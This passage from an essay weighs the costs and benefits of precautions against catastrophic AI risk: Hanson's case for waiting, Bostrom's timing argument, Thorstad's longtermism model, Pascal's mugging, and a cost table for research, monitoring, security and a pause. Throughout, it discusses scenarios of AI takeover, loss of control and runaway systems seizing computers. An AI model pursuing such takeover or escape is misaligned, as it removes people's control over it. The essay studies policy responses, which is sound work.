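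Longer lives change the answer even more. *The AI Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones, found that a large risk of extinction is worth running only in special cases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises these cases as ones where the value people get from growth keeps rising almost logarithmically, or where people expect to live much longer. Extra years of life are easy to weigh against a chance of losing all the years one has left. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% chance of immediate death is worth accepting if survival brings five more months.

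Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die. Counting only existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

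But adding up years of life can give strange answers. If survivors could expect another thousand years, accepting a 90% chance of killing everybody would raise the average remaining life from 40 years to 100. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out important considerations, including the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk.

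A risk can be worth taking and still be worth reducing. By Growiec and Prettner's figures, with θ at 1, a planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction to get the fast growth. The same planner would also give up about a quarter of all consumption, every year, to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later.

### Why not wait?

Even a serious risk doesn't justify a precaution that fails to reduce it, has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or would work much better if taken twenty years later. Robin Hanson's case against early effort is mainly about timing.

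In his 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared future AI systems to organisations. Firms and nations are more powerful than any individual and in some ways cleverer, yet people mostly keep them under control. Outsiders can sue an organisation, stop trading with it, shame it or vote for politicians who will restrain it, without understanding its motives or approving its every action. Its owners also have reason to keep control, because they stand to lose their investment and face retaliation. Since people knew so little about the design of future AI, Hanson asked, "why not mostly wait" and deal with any problems when they appear?

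He accepted that foom would be an exception. Nobody can sue or boycott a system that has become more powerful than everyone else combined, so safety would depend on its initial design. So someone who thinks foom is unlikely should see much less value in working on AI risk today.

In 2019, Hanson gave AI Impacts two more general reasons for delay. People will know more later, and money they save now will have grown. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have had no idea what to study, and a field of experts founded then would have waited centuries for either problem to appear. He also worried that the public would hear so many early warnings about AI that it would ignore later ones.

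These reasons can be strong. A billion dollars invested at 5% a year grows to $1.6 billion in ten years. If by then researchers know enough to make each dollar five times as effective, spending the money then does about eight times as much good as spending it now.

However, the eightfold gain is worthless against a danger that leaves no later time to spend the money. Hanson himself told AI Impacts that if a takeover happens all at once, people can influence it only beforehand, and since they can't predict the date, they have to act early. His low probability for foom therefore justifies spending little on it, but not delaying that spending. The case for waiting is much stronger for slower dangers, where people can learn from the first failures.

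This also helps reconcile Hanson's later views with the 2010 report that he thought a 1% risk justified precautions because the world was at stake. Only a handful of people worked on the problem in 2010, but by 2017 he described the work as "something of an industry". He could consistently have thought that a 1% risk deserved a few researchers but not hundreds, or he may simply have become more sceptical.

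A commenter on the 2017 post makes a stronger case for waiting. The commenter argues that real systems will start out weak, so people can learn to control them and use the friendlier ones to help with the rest. The commenter adds that a company which loses control of its system bears the loss itself, so it has every reason to be careful. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. For a firm worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of destruction is an expected loss of $10 billion. For Americans, the same 1% chance is an expected loss of $48 trillion at the official value of a life, so the firm's incentive to be careful is thousands of times too weak.

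Hanson told AI Impacts that useful safety work usually starts from concrete designs, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. For engineered AI, much of what he wanted to wait for now exists. Researchers can test commercial agents and study incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. His year-1000 comparison still applies if the first system capable of a fast takeover works on quite different principles from today's agents.

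Political precautions may also get easier as the danger becomes visible. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people close to the threshold could see the danger in what existing systems can do. But he expects this only if progress is gradual. If progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory could gain a lead of many effective years before governments had agreed on anything.

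### What if future generations count?

Bostrom and other longtermists give a different reason for precautions. If humanity survives, it may last for millions of years, so extinction would prevent a vast number of good lives. If the future could hold 10^16 people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today.

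Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly dangerous technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, for reasons voters already accept.

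The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the benefits are so large in the first place. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Riley Harris summarises, starts from a simple model. Let every century that humanity survives be worth v, and let each carry the same risk r of extinction. A world that has just survived one century can expect, counting that century, a total value of v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The policy is therefore worth

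f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it altogether is worth only one century, which is valuable but not astronomically so.

By the same formula, a precaution against AI is worth less when other dangers are greater. If the background risk is 10% a century, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, and cutting today's risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth about five weeks of human civilisation. If the background risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect a thousand more centuries, and the same cut is worth ten years. So someone who thinks a fast takeover is the only serious danger we face, and puts its probability at 1%, has a stronger longtermist reason to prevent it than someone who expects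 a new danger of the same kind every century.

Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before a long safe one. Thorstad agrees that this would restore the enormous value of survival if later centuries were also better than this one. The danger would have to fall below 1% a century within about fifty centuries. He examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none convincing. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has made that argument precise. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the growth model behind this idea treats consumption as the source of the danger, and new technology seems a more likely cause. Settling other planets would do little to protect us from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

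Readers of Harris's summary pointed out that Thorstad had set aside what many of them considered the main reason to believe in a time of perils. If a well-behaved superintelligence could keep the peace and block later threats, surviving the arrival of AI once might make humanity safe for a very long time. Another reader thought Thorstad was right to leave this out because it needs a long separate argument. I think the omission is serious for a one-off danger like a fast takeover. But the dispute matters only to people whose case for precautions relies on the distant future. Thorstad's model doesn't affect the $483 billion figure, which is based only on people already alive.

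### Is one percent small enough for Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced and Bostrom later retold. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives in return. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer to a trillion lives, then a trillion trillion. However unlikely you think the magic is, he can name a number large enough to make the expected value of handing over your wallet positive. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning.

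Philosophers call the view that leads to this result fanaticism. It holds that any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a better outcome, provided that outcome is good enough. Critics of work on AI risk sometimes say that this work relies on the same mistake.

The accusation of fanaticism fails at a risk of 1%. About 41,000 Americans, or 0.012% of the population, die on the roads each year, so the chance of dying that way over an 80-year lifetime is about 1%. People wear seat belts because of that risk, and nobody considers them fanatical for it. A risk of 0.1% equals about eight years of road danger, and a risk of 0.01% equals about ten months. Ordinary reasoning still works at all of these probabilities. The possible loss is also fixed at the number of people alive, whereas Pascal's mugger can raise his offer whenever he likes.

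The worry is stronger when it concerns how much a single precaution helps. A programme might have only a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one donor's share of that chance could be far smaller. But small contributions to a large effort are common. A single vote almost never decides an election, yet it still makes sense to ask what all the votes achieve together. Similarly, if a million people each give $1,000, we should ask whether their combined $1 billion lowers the risk enough to justify the spending.

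The argument does become fanatical when someone multiplies a guess of one in a trillion by 10^16 future lives to defend a programme that would probably achieve nothing. Any error in the guess is multiplied too, so the result is unreliable. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today can't justify such a programme, because cutting the risk by one in a trillion is worth less than $5,000 to all Americans combined.

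### What each precaution would have to achieve

The table shows how much each of four precautions must reduce risk to justify its cost, assuming a population of 340 million Americans and a value of $14.2 million per life. The $10 billion for research is Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for a decade of AI safety and governance work. The other costs are rough assumptions for illustration.

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Cut needed (percentage points) | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk | Share of a 0.01% risk |
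|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safety and governance | $10 billion | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Monitoring of large AI projects | $20 billion | 0.0004 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Much stronger computer security | $200 billion | 0.004 | 0.4% | 4% | 41% |
| A one-year pause in AI development | $5.1 trillion | 0.11 | 11% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the benefits came only after ten years, a 7% discount rate would roughly double all the required cuts.

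The pause is expensive because it delays AI's benefits. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, valued at $4.3 trillion. Delaying a 3% gain in national output adds another $0.9 trillion. Someone who expects less from AI would put the cost lower.

At a risk of 1%, research, monitoring and security are worthwhile even if they remove only a small share of the danger, and a pause is worthwhile if it removes more than about a tenth. At 0.1%, a pause would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. At 0.01%, research and monitoring are still worthwhile if they are reasonably effective. Security would have to remove two-fifths of the danger, which would be difficult, but it also protects hospitals, banks and power stations from ordinary criminals and may be worth the money for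 that reason alone.

A precaution may need to reduce risk only slightly to be worth its cost, but it could also increase risk. Damon Binder estimates that $100 million of brain-emulation research would reduce existential risk by three in a million. By this arithmetic, that reduction would be worth about $14 billion to Americans. But the same research could increase the total risk by bringing engineered AI slightly nearer. Safety research can also backfire. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish developers would accept more. If safety techniques lead such developers to release systems they would otherwise have held back, some of the benefit is lost.

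Monitoring has an extra advantage when nobody knows how large the risk is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%, which averages 1%. A pause that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth its cost only if the true risk were 9.1%. If monitoring revealed the true risk in time, a government could pause only in that case, which in this example would be worth nearly $4 trillion more than pausing regardless. A takeover that lasted hours would leave no time to act on the information, but signs of unusually fast progress might appear earlier.

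To lower the risk, a pause also has to lead to better safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running an AI system from the danger of building a stronger one. The first adds up month by month, and the second depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down without better safety research therefore leaves the second danger unchanged and adds months of the first.

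Gan's numerical scenario assumes a much higher risk than Hanson's, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. In Gan's alternative, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops AI at the original pace, reaching every milestone the same number of months late. Because it has more chips by then, it can keep that pace with a smaller share of them and use the rest for more safety research. This lowers the risk to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, the cheapest version takes seven and a half months of safety work and costs customers 4.1% of that value.

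If the same plan cut a 1% risk in the same proportion, it would remove about 0.9 percentage points, eight times the reduction needed to justify a one-year pause in the table. If the risk were 0.1%, the plan would fall just short of that threshold. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so this case for pausing is much less certain than the scenario's exact figures suggest. A country that paused alone would also have to worry about competitors. Gan uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the nearest rival would catch up in about a year.

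The AI Futures Project has suggested another rule, which would cap the existential risk that each company may create at, for example, 1% a month. This would do very little if the total risk is only 1%, because that averages less than 0.06% a month over the eighteen months that the group expects the most dangerous period to last. Someone who accepts Hanson's figure would have to set the cap far lower for it to have any effect, and no assessor could measure a risk that small.

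### How the answer changes for emulations

The total risk from an emulation transition depends on how likely emulations are to arrive before other advanced AI. If that chance is 5%, and the transition would then have a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk is 0.15%. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% instead, the total is 1.5%. These totals are close to the risks in the table, but the case for waiting is stronger for an emulation transition.

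Researchers would probably emulate a mouse before a person, and nobody has yet emulated a worm convincingly. A government could therefore pay a few people to follow the field now and plan to spend more once a mouse emulation works. If that is twenty years away, delaying a $100 million programme until then reduces the present value of its cost to about $38 million, at a 5% annual discount rate. The programme would also have real emulations to study. Hanson's example of the year 1000 applies better to brain emulation than to today's AI agents.

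We might still get little warning if there is a large hardware overhang, or if human-level AI takes over the research and goes from emulating a mouse brain to emulating a human one in about a year. It would take longer than that to write rules on who may copy an emulation, who owns the copies and whether they can vote, and drafting them early costs almost nothing. Better computer security would also help in both scenarios, because a runaway AI or a runaway group of emulations could use stolen computers to expand.

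Restricting brain research now would be much harder to justify, because it would delay treatments for brain diseases to prevent a transition that probably won't come first. Valuing each life at $14.2 million also fails to capture some of the dangers. If emulations gradually lose their capacity for happiness while the remaining humans live comfortably on their investments, a calculation that counts only deaths puts the loss at zero. Anyone who considers that outcome a catastrophe has to give some weight to the future itself, and then has to answer Thorstad's argument.
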